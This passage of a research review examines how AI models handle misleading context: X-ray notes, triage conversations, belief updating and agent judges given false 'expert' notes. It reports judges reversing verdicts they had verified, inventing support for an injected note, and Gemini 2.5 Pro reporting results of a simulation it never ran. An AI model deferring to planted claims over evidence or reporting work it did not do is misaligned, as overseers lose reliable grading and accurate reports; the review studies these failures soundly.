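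A small follow-up with GPT-5.5 suggests that some of the switches happened because the model deferred to the written context. Lee and colleagues reran the 73 cases with an instruction to prefer the image when the context disagreed with it. Switches fell from 77 to 41 percent under the preliminary note and from 55 to 37 percent under the earlier report, so in many cases the model could still get the right answer from the image despite the misleading text. An instruction that only called the image the primary evidence made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable notes, so the instruction to prefer the image may have made the model ignore notes in general, including good ones.

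### Swapping the text and swapping the image

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models the easier task of deciding whether an X-ray was normal. They used 500 normal cases from the same archive and 500 with exactly one of five conditions. Each X-ray came with its own text, with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, or with no text. They also kept the text and swapped or removed the image. The table shows the accuracy of four of the eight models. After an image swap, the original diagnosis still counted as correct, so a high score there means the model followed the text.

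| Model | Image and text | Text only | Image only | Text swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% | 78% |

When every text pointed the wrong way, GPT-5 scored 18 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 17 percent. A system that ignored the image and was normally right 83 percent of the time from the text would score 17 percent in the same test. Both models could get some information from the image when they had nothing else, but when the text and the image disagreed, they behaved almost as if there were no image.

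Whether that is an error depends on what the text was. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in some places as the patient's clinical history and in others as the radiologist's report on the X-ray. If it was the report, it nearly contained the answer, since the archive's labels derive from such reports. A text that is right 83 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 4.9, and an image reading that is right 67 percent of the time has a ratio of about 2. If their errors are independent and equally common in both directions, a conflict between them leaves odds of 2.4 to 1 in favour of the text. GPT-5 would then be right to follow the text in a typical conflict, but should be less confident than when the two agree. Restrepo and colleagues object that the image is the primary evidence and the report only an interpretation of it. That is a good reason for a radiologist to trust the image,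 but a weaker one for a model that reads it correctly two times in three. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference here either.

Another experiment in the study tested context that should have mattered much less. Restrepo and colleagues kept the current image and text and added up to five invented reports dated 3 to 12 months earlier: a brain scan, an abdominal scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray. If the current X-ray was abnormal, all the old reports were normal, and if it was normal, they were all abnormal.

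| Model | Accuracy with no history | Accuracy with five old reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |
| MedGemma | 84% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |

A normal knee is very weak evidence about the lungs, so if a model moves towards "normal" because of one, that shift is almost purely an error. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA 1.5 lost 13 or 14 points this way. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed a text about the current X-ray but mostly disregarded the old reports, which turned fewer than 3 percent of their correct answers wrong. This contradicts Restrepo and colleagues' conclusion that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative. The old reports did include one on an earlier chest X-ray, which a radiologist would want to see. Because the researchers added the reports cumulatively, the totals don't show how much of the loss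 that report caused.

AI models can often answer questions designed around an image without seeing it. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested a frontier model on 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, all supposed to require a medical image. The model consistently answered 38 of them correctly whether it received the image or a blank white rectangle. It needed the image for only four. In one run with the blank rectangle, the model noted that the image was missing in 35 cases but still answered confidently in 29 of them.

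But a model that fails to respond to a changed image is not necessarily following the text. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about X-rays, with no patient history, and then swapped in an X-ray for which the answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Three better vision-language models changed only 48 to 54 percent of their previously correct answers, when they should have changed all of them. A simpler program that received only the image changed 60 percent. Much of the models' failure to change their answers therefore probably comes from reading images badly.

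### What clinical history does to radiologists

In the same study, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent at reading the images in a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 percent. By the reasoning that applied to GPT-5, a written note should sway radiologists less than it sways the systems.

Accurate notes generally help radiologists. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies. Sixteen measured accuracy, and most of those found an improvement. The gain is often modest. In a 1997 experiment described in *Radiology reporting*, five radiologists' accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent when they received the clinical information. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease in cases drawn from 324 patients. Having the patient's history brought their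 estimates 4 percent closer to the consensus of five specialists.

The studies in the review that used suggestive or wrong histories are closer to the experiments on models. Doubilet and Herman (1981) showed radiologists seven chest X-rays with subtle abnormalities. They detected 38 percent of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84 percent when it hinted at them. The history had also suggested all nine of their false positives. Babcook and colleagues (1993) chose children's X-rays that were hard to interpret and paired some of the normal ones with a history suggesting a lung infection. Radiologists reported significantly more signs of disease on those normal films, and their overall performance fell slightly. Leslie and colleagues (2000) found that five of their 50 scan requests contained incorrect information, and in three of those cases the reports became less accurate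 after the radiologists read it.

Radiologists can evidently make the same kind of error as the models, but nobody has given them the misleading notes from MC-CXR, so we don't know whether they make it as often. The nearest comparison uses genuine histories. In *Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Test, Shah and colleagues, 2013), six radiologists read 100 children's X-rays without any history and again six months later with it. On average, they changed their answer about one particular sign of pneumonia in 10 of the 100 X-rays, with a range from 6 to 19. The models in MC-CXR changed 31 percent of their correct answers when they received a genuine indication, but they were choosing among 12 answers instead of two. Three of the radiologists became more likely to report the sign and two less likely, so the history did not push everyone towards reporting disease.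 Some of the changes would probably have happened on a second reading even without the history.

A patient's history can also help radiologists detect abnormalities. In an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues (1994), included in the review by Castillo and colleagues, nine readers looked for abnormalities on 64 children's X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.675 without a history, 0.745 when they read it before looking at the X-rays and 0.693 when they read it afterwards. If the history had only changed how likely they thought an abnormality was, it should have helped equally in either order, so it probably helped them decide where to look. A briefing that draws attention to a faint but real shadow can improve a reader's ability to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, as well as change how readily they report an abnormality.

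Agarwal and colleagues also used a program's predictions as a briefing, showing them to the radiologists in some cases. The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Their assessments moved towards its predictions but became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the program was uncertain. According to the model of belief updating that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement and treated them as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

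## Revising a first judgement when new evidence arrives

The X-ray experiments gave a model the note and the image together, but evidence about a radar contact keeps arriving. Suppose an officer's briefing supports an 80 percent chance that the contact is an attacker. Three independent observations follow, each twice as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. The probability should fall to 67 percent, then 50, then 33.

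A system that misreads one of the three observations as balanced ends at 50 percent, and further evidence can still make up for the mistake. Another system might weigh every observation correctly, but always against the officer's original 80 percent instead of its own latest estimate. It would report 67 percent after each of the three observations, and still after ten. A test with a single observation would not reveal this error.

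### Triage from a growing conversation

An emergency nurse has to decide how urgently a patient needs care while still finding out what is wrong. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for a patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for one who needs no tests or other hospital resources. The nurse first asks about the chief complaint, the patient's reason for coming, and then takes vital signs and a medical history.

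Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether six language models rate patients more accurately as a conversation goes on. They used language models to turn real patient records with known ratings into 425 simulated conversations, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model rated the patient after the first four turns, which cover the complaint, and again after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the remaining turns. Each rating came from a separate prompt containing the conversation so far, so the models did not see their own earlier ratings.

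The researchers measured agreement with the true ratings by quadratic weighted kappa:

agreement = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared error expected by chance

The error is the square of the number of levels between the model's rating and the true one, so being two levels out counts four times as much as being one level out. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table shows the models' scores on the simulated conversations and on the complete patient record. The last two columns show how the score for the whole conversation changed when the researchers deleted the complaint or moved it to the end.

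| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Complaint deleted | Complaint moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
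| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

No model improved significantly after the complaint, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. Agreement was higher on the clinician-written conversations, ending between 0.48 and 0.63, but it did not reliably rise there either. With only 50 of these conversations, the test could have missed a sizeable gain. The estimated change for Claude Opus 4.6 was +0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.24.

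Three clinicians and the six models rated 50 of the simulated conversations, choosing when to commit to a rating. The clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. The clinicians tended to wait for the later turns, whereas in the full set of simulated conversations every model committed by the halfway point more than two-thirds of the time. The clinicians were co-authors of the study but did not see the true ratings or the models' answers. Given their scores, missing information is unlikely to explain the plateau, at least in these 50 conversations. The models ran without extended reasoning, but turning it on did not remove the plateau.

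Srirag and colleagues call the effect anchoring on the chief complaint, but their experiment counts against anchoring in the usual sense, where information has more influence because it comes first. When they moved the complaint to the end, no model's final agreement changed significantly. Shuffling the turns also made little difference to final agreement. If the models relied on the complaint, its content mattered more than its position.

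Even that reliance was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Deleting the complaint barely hurt the performance of Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma by the end of the conversation. The models could usually work out a similar complaint from the remaining turns. Perhaps they form a general idea of the problem from whatever turns they receive and rate the urgency of that problem, giving little weight to details such as a dangerously fast pulse. This would explain why adding the later turns and deleting the first ones both changed so little.

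The complaint is also true, unlike a false briefing. The official triage procedure uses it, together with the first vital signs, to identify the most urgent patients, so a model is right to start from it. The study therefore can't show how far a wrong label would mislead a model, but it suggests that later evidence might not correct the error.

For the four open models, Srirag and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the true rating, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the simulated conversations, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first and last checkpoints, so the typical probability of the true rating fell by a factor of two to six. The later turns evidently affected the models, because a model that ignored them would have kept the same probabilities.

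Srirag and colleagues conclude that the evidence moved the models in the wrong direction, but the models may have become more certain of ratings they already favoured. Guessing evenly among the five levels gives the true rating a surprisal of 1.61. The models averaged between 2.2 and 8.5 after the complaint, so they must already have been confidently wrong in many cases. If a model's confidence in a wrong rating rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the surprisal of the true rating typically rises by at least 2.3, but the verdict stays the same. In the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three models and fell for the smaller Gemma.

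Claude and GPT-5.5 could find relevant facts in the later turns. When asked to list warning signs, they agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. This suggests that the difficulty is in turning such facts into a rating, although the surprisal figures come from the other four models.

### Keeping a conclusion that the evidence has defeated

It is hard to say exactly how much one remark by a patient should change a triage rating. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented words and formal rules. For example, if atools normally glow and Deraw is an atool, then Deraw glows unless a later update says that Deraw is an exception. A program works out the correct answer after every update, and a model can't have learned about atools in training.

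Nine models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, answered 18,390 questions in 900 conversations. Some conversations used default rules like the one about atools. Others used a hierarchy of categories, in which each category inherits properties from the one above unless an exception blocks them. After each update the model had to say whether the conclusion followed, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". For the main comparison, Sadhu and colleagues took the cases in which the model had just answered "yes":

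gap = accuracy after a supporting update − accuracy after a defeating update

The last column of the table shows how often the model stuck to its first answer in conversations with default rules where the correct answer changed.

| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inherited properties | Stuck to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 | 48% |
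| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 12% |

Of the 19 gaps that the researchers could test, 17 were statistically significant. With default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 percent of the updates that defeated its conclusion. GPT-5-mini also missed most of these updates when they arrived, but it almost never kept its first answer throughout a conversation in which the correct answer changed. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 without reasoning often did.

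Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the gap may have a simpler cause. A model that answers "yes" regardless of the evidence will always be right after a supporting update and always wrong after a defeating one. The comparison includes no cases where the model has answered "no" and an update should change the answer to "yes", so it cannot distinguish a tendency to keep a conclusion from a tendency to answer "yes".

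Reluctance to change an answer also helps when new information is irrelevant. In branching hierarchies, some updates concern a category that has no bearing on the question. GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 percent of these updates, and Llama 3.1 8B after 36 percent. Llama 3.1 8B also had the largest gap for inherited properties, at 0.48, so it often kept its answer when it should have changed it. Together, these errors amount to poor discrimination, in signal detection terms, between relevant and irrelevant updates.

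In the conversations with default rules, the models also had to answer whether the update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 percent of the defeating updates as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3 percent of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 percent. This resembles deference, except that the models were keeping to their own answer.

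The two answers need not contradict each other, though. In ordinary English, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, even if the conclusion no longer holds under DERELAB's rules. The models also judged the conclusion first, so they had not yet labelled the update when they failed to revise. Asking for the label first did not help. Gemma 4 31B's share of correct labels fell from 97.0 to 26.4 percent, and the gap for Qwen3 without reasoning rose from 0.67 to 0.82. Correct labels therefore depended partly on what the model had just been asked, which makes them weak evidence that it already understood the update when it judged the conclusion.

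### Evidence that models overreact

Other experiments have found models giving up their earlier beliefs too easily. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about a data set, tests them and looks for results that change its beliefs. In February 2026, they added to the paper a small test of how GPT-4o combines old beliefs with new evidence. They estimated the model's belief by asking it repeatedly whether a hypothesis was true. For "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan", the estimate was 0.96, but it fell to 0.51 after the model read 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting ones.

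The researchers conclude that GPT-4o ignored its earlier belief. Their method pools the answers from before and after the evidence, which gives 0.74, but the correct figure depends on where the facts came from. If each supporting fact exactly cancelled a contradicting one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the belief should have stayed at 0.96. If the facts were a fair sample of what is known about health and lifespan, most of them should have been supportive, so an even split would be evidence against the hypothesis. The study also tested only one hypothesis on one model from 2024, so the result is more an example than a measurement of how models generally behave.

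Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, ran a much larger test. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions by proposing small batches of experiments over ten rounds. The researchers looked up the results in seven published data sets. The prompts gave the options their real chemical names, gave them generic labels, or disguised them as things like cars and trees. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then read each model's reasoning and estimated the probability that model assigned to each option being part of the best combination. The analysis of beliefs left out one data set that did not suit this method.

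Akke and colleagues judged the changes in belief by the Martingale property, under which a rational agent does not expect its next revision to raise or lower its estimate on average. If a system expects the next observation to lower its estimate on average, it already has a reason to lower the estimate now. The roulette gambler broke the same averaging rule, which here applies at every step.

The test fits a straight line to many revisions:

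change in belief = constant + M × current belief

For a rational agent, M should be zero. If a system's 80 percent estimates for radar contacts fall to 70 percent on average after the next observation, while its 20 percent estimates rise to 30, the changes are −10 and +10 points. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −20, and dividing by the 60 points between the original estimates gives an M of −1/3. This counts as overreaction, because the system keeps going too far and coming back. If the 80 percent estimates instead rose to 85 on average and the 20 percent estimates fell to 15, M would be +1/6. This would count as entrenchment, because the system would be moving further in the direction it already leaned.

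Measurement errors can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. A reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, which makes M negative. Akke and colleagues corrected for this by bringing in the belief from one round earlier, whose error should be unrelated to the errors in the next two:

corrected M = Cov(next change, previous belief) ÷ Cov(current belief, previous belief)

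Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. The researchers tested both versions of the score on a simulated rational agent with noisy readings. The uncorrected score was −0.035, and the corrected score was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Even with the correction, all five models overreacted with every kind of prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. However, the correction assumes that GPT-5-mini's errors were independent from round to round, and errors that persisted across rounds could still look like overreaction.

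A negative score also doesn't show which belief was wrong. If a system reports 95 percent confidence based on a briefing that supports only 60 percent, and then responds properly to the evidence, its estimates will fall on average. The test will record overreaction even though the mistake was in the starting belief. Overconfident starting beliefs may explain part of the large first movement, but the scores were negative in later rounds too.

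In tests where researchers can calculate the correct probabilities, models err in both directions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior probabilities and the exact probability of every result, then compared its answers with those from Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the five models went badly wrong after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability.

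The newer models came close to the exact answer with reasoning switched on. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but reported results from a simulation it had not run. Once it could run code, it matched the correct program. These results show that models can combine evidence very well when they are given all the probabilities, but a model reading a radar track or a patient's history has to work out the likelihoods itself.

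An earlier study by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models update more consistently. They took probabilities directly from models trained only to predict text and applied a consistency check similar to the one in BASIL. For instance, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised the odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, and compared this with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. The correlation between actual and implied changes ranged from about 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters. Across models, it rose closely in line with the logarithm of model size.

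The larger models still revised their judgements too little. The slope between implied and actual changes, which should be 1, was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models that Imran and colleagues list. If a model's own figures implied that a remark should multiply the odds by four, the model typically multiplied them by between 1.5 and 2. The study therefore supports the view that larger models are more consistent, but not that they overreact. None of its models had more than 15 billion parameters or had been trained to follow instructions.

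### What might reconcile the findings

Random measurement error may explain some of the conflict, because it could make the same model fail the two tests in opposite ways. Random error in measured beliefs biases the uncorrected Martingale score towards overreaction. In the test by Imran and colleagues, random error in the implied changes would flatten the slope and make a model appear to update too little.

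The amount of background knowledge might also matter. Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment when models had a lot of background knowledge but received no new data, and overreaction when models had no useful background knowledge and the data were weak. Their own models had both background knowledge and weak data, and they overreacted. DERELAB does not fit this pattern, because its models had no background knowledge about the invented words and still held to their conclusions.

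The strength of the evidence explains more of the results. Akke and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and language models have shown the same overreaction to weak evidence. A system that treats every observation as favouring one side by 2 to 1 would behave like this. It would revise its judgement too much when the true ratio was 1.1 to 1 and too little when it was 10 to 1. Many models barely revised their judgements in DERELAB, where a defeating update settles the question, but models revised theirs too much in the biochemical study, where a few results from a vast range of possible experiments settled very little.

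Where the earlier belief is stored may also matter. DERELAB was a continuing conversation, so the model's previous "yes" was still in its context when the next update arrived. GPT-4o's belief about health and lifespan came from its training, and only the 50 facts were in the context. Both results would follow if material in the context tends to outweigh what a model learned in training. A briefing is also in the context, so DERELAB is the closer comparison. But none of these studies compared runs with and without the same belief in the context, and the triage models plateaued even without seeing their earlier ratings.

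A model can also rely too much on early evidence and overreact to new evidence in the same case. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games that required inferring something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card. They trained simple programs to predict the hidden fact from the models' internal states. In four of five tasks, these predictions were more accurate than the models' stated answers, so a model's answer can leave out information it holds internally. The internal estimates gave extra weight to both the first and the most recent observations, and in long games they moved further from what Bayes' rule requires.

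If the same holds for the radar contact, a model would give too much weight to the first evidence it received and to the latest radar reading, and too little to a climb recorded halfway through the track.

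## AI agents that can check the evidence themselves

In most experiments so far, the model could only read what the researchers gave it, but an agent with tools can look for evidence itself. If an officer tells it that a radar contact is hostile, it can pull the altitude from the ship's records, look up the identification code and compare the track with airline timetables. The hope is that such checks will correct a false briefing, because one good check can outweigh it. Suppose the officer's word supports odds of 19 to 1 in favour of an attack, or 95 percent. If the track matches a scheduled flight, and such a match is 100 times as likely from an airliner as from an attacking aircraft, the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, or 16 percent. But the agent has to run the check, read the result correctly and base its verdict on it.

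Agents sometimes test what a user tells them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave 27 agents requests such as deactivating a customer's account even though the record showed that she was still assigned to one project. On average, the agents went ahead in 67 percent of runs when the user made no claim about projects, but in only 28 percent when the user falsely said she had none. They treated the false claim as something to check, and opened the records that could refute it about three times as often as when the user made no claim.

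A claim about other records had the opposite effect in another task, where a search showed one reservation in a customer's name but gave a count of two matches. Eighteen agents cancelled the reservation they could see in 65 percent of runs, and in 78 percent when the user said it was the only one. They did not look for the second reservation more often when the user made this claim. The two kinds of task differed in several ways, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

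Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second record when the search included it in the number of matches, and then never cancelled. But when the search returned the first match with no sign of another, they cancelled in 93 to 100 percent of runs. A reused track number could mislead an agent in the same way, by returning real data about the wrong aircraft.

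### A false note from an expert

Developers increasingly use one agent to grade another's work. The judging agent receives a full record of what the other agent did, and has tools to run the code, query the database or open the files. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether these tools protect the judge from a false briefing. They used four models as judges and five sets of tasks. Three sets came from AJ-Bench, a collection for testing such judges, and covered databases, files and web research. The others were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has bugs to fix in real software. Each judge graded about 980 pieces of work as successful or not, and the researchers took the correct verdicts from each data set's automatic checks.

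Each judge first graded every piece of work three times without a note, and the majority verdict served as the baseline. The judge then graded the same work three more times with a note in the system prompt that contradicted the baseline. The note stated, without giving reasons, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it did not meet some requirements or, if the baseline verdict was "failed", that it met them all.

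| Judging agent | Correct without the note | Harmful flips, of correct verdicts | Helpful flips, of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 (38%) | 150 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 (11%) | 81 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 (24%) | 126 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 (28%) | 120 (42%) |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40 percent of correct verdicts, which is the average of Opus's rates on the five sets of tasks. Individual rates ranged from 3 percent, for Sonnet on the bug fixes, to 77 percent, for Qwen on the databases, where 36 of 47 correct verdicts flipped. Sonnet was judging its own work in the bug-fix and command-line sets, which may have made it less likely to find fault with it.

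Some verdicts would probably have flipped without any note. Three runs reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it, and in one of the published examples the baseline runs split two to one. But chance cannot explain most of Opus's flips unless its verdicts were far less stable than Sonnet's.

If the note appeared only where it was false, Opus would go from the most accurate of the four judges to the least accurate, at 47.0 percent. Whether it was wrong to follow the note is a different matter. Because the note always contradicted the baseline verdict, it was wrong about three-quarters of the time, and a real expert should do much better. Suppose that experts' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and that a note agreeing with the judge changes nothing. Notes would then improve accuracy overall if the share of correct ones exceeded

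break-even share = harmful flips ÷ (harmful flips + helpful flips)

This comes to 66 percent for Opus, 62 for GPT-OSS, 57 for Qwen and 49 for Sonnet. An expert who was right 80 percent of the time would therefore make even Opus more accurate on average. In some cases, though, the judge would still be following the note over evidence it had seen for itself.

Brown and colleagues attributed about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one web-research task, an agent had claimed that a director's list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked the judge's access. In the baseline run the judge assumed the claim was true, but when given the note it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't there. In another 38 percent of the helpful flips the judge reconsidered evidence it already had, and in 29 percent it adopted the note's verdict,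 which happened to be right.

### What makes the note persuasive

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed pieces of work and a list of seven or nine kinds of error. Sonnet had to mark which kinds each piece contained. The notes named every kind on the list, and the researchers measured how many more Sonnet then marked, as a share of those it had left unmarked:

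effect = (kinds marked with note − kinds marked without) ÷ (all kinds − kinds marked without)

| What varied | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or request | States that the work contains the errors | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat the errors as already found | 46% |
| | Says a review flagged the errors and they should be verified | 22% |
| | Tells the judge to verify them | 24% |
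| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Stated confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message at the end | 66% |
| | One assistant turn at the end | 43% |
| | 25 assistant turns throughout the record | 42% |

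Much of this pattern is sensible. A reader should give more weight to a definite statement than to a guess, and more to an expert than to another model if experts have been more reliable. Repeating the note 25 times did not increase its effect, so Sonnet does not seem to have counted the copies as independent reports. Operators normally give instructions in the system prompt, which might explain some of the effect of placement.

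The size of the shifts is harder to justify. Sonnet could already inspect the work, yet an expert's unsupported assertion led it to mark 80 percent of the errors it had previously left unmarked. But nobody had established which errors were actually there, so some of the additions may have been correct. The researchers ran this experiment only on Sonnet, the judge that flipped least in the main test.

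False notes of failure flipped a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five kinds of task. On the database tasks, false notes of failure flipped 61 percent of correct passes, while false notes of success flipped 34 percent of correct fails. The figures were 50 and 18 percent for files, 53 and 14 for web research, and 28 and 5 for the command line. Only the bug fixes showed the reverse pattern, at 21 and 36 percent. In Liu and Gao's code reviews, by contrast, false assurances were harmful and false alarms helped. Notes of failure may have had more effect on most tasks here because a single unmet requirement is enough to fail a piece of work, and a judge looking for one can usually find something. For the bug fixes, Brown and colleagues suggest that passing tests were hard to dismiss, and that the models may have seen these well-known tasks in training.

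Even a casual remark had some effect. Brown and colleagues repeated the main test with a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought the agent might not have finished. This note flipped 11 percent of correct verdicts on average across judges and tasks, or 8 percent when all correct verdicts were pooled. In the matched comparison, the expert's note flipped 31 and 26 percent. Some verdicts flip by chance, and these make up a larger share of the flips when the total is this small, so the remark's own effect is probably somewhat smaller than 8 to 11 percent.

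### From the right evidence to the wrong verdict

One task was to add 200 customers to a music shop's database. In a baseline run, the judge counted the new rows, checked their identification numbers and blank fields, and compared some records with the originals. It concluded with 99 percent confidence that the work was successful. In another run, a note told it that an expert had verified that the agent had definitely failed. The run went as follows:

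1. The judge made the same kinds of checks and found all 200 rows, correctly filled in.
2. It wrote that the database evidence was clear, but that it would now reconcile this with the expert's claim. It counted the customers again and got the same result.
3. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, then wrote: "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."
4. It reported failure with 70 percent confidence.

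If the judge's original 99 percent was justified, the odds of success were 99 to 1. If an expert who is right 95 percent of the time, whether the work succeeded or failed, then said it had failed, the odds would drop to about 5 to 1, or an 84 percent chance of success. For the chance of failure to reach 70 percent, the expert would have to be about 230 times as likely to report failure when the work had failed as when it had succeeded.

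Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. The judge investigates much as before and reaches the right conclusion, but then reverses it. In a second failure, which they call hallucination, the judge invents support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but then failed the work, claiming that the agent had used a backup folder instead of the real one. That folder was the one the agent was meant to use.

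The third is under-investigation, in which the judge stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. For example, an agent was supposed to analyse a company's employee records but instead made up a table with 12 rows. In the baseline run, the judge queried the real tables, found 300,024 employees and rated the work 25 percent complete. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge examined only the made-up table. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this minor and rated the work 95 percent complete.

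Over-trust made up 75 percent of Opus's harmful flips and 67 percent of Sonnet's, while the failures of Qwen and GPT-OSS were more evenly spread. Brown and colleagues attribute the 75 percent to Opus 4.6 in their introduction and also name 4.6 in an appendix on how they sampled the failures, but their main results and tables name Opus 4.7. The references to 4.6 are probably a mistake, but they leave some doubt about which version produced the failures they classified.

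These figures suggest that the two Claude judges mostly deferred to the note and less often misread the evidence. But Brown and colleagues' definition of over-trust also includes cases where the judge gave the same fact a different weight. In one, an agent had called a Chinese fiddle in a museum a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a kind of huqin. Two of three baseline runs accepted the answer. All three runs with the note rejected it, although the judge had found the same information about the two names. If the note caused the change, the judge misread the evidence, so 67 to 75 percent is an upper limit for deference.

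Three language models, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, assigned the failure modes by majority vote. Opus voted and broke ties, so it helped to classify its own failures. The percentages also include changes in ratings of qualities such as the agent's reasoning, for which no automatic check could supply a correct answer.

A human check supports the main finding. Three annotators, who did not see the models' labels, classified 97 harmful flips in plain success-or-failure verdicts. By majority vote, they labelled 73 percent as over-trust, 18 percent as under-investigation and 9 percent as hallucination. The models labelled 26 of the 97 as hallucination, compared with the annotators' nine, so the models probably overstated how common it was. Both the annotators and the models had to rely on what the judges wrote, which may not be what produced the verdicts.

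Brown and colleagues also found that the two Claude judges flipped more often in longer investigations, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23 between the number of turns and a harmful flip. For the two open models, the correlations were negative, at −0.12 and −0.27. The judges chose how long to investigate, so these correlations don't show whether investigating longer made Claude more susceptible. Difficult cases probably take longer and are also easier to overturn, and a judge that finds evidence against the note may keep looking because of the conflict. An experimenter would have to set the length of the investigation to separate these explanations.

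### Which evidence an agent looks for

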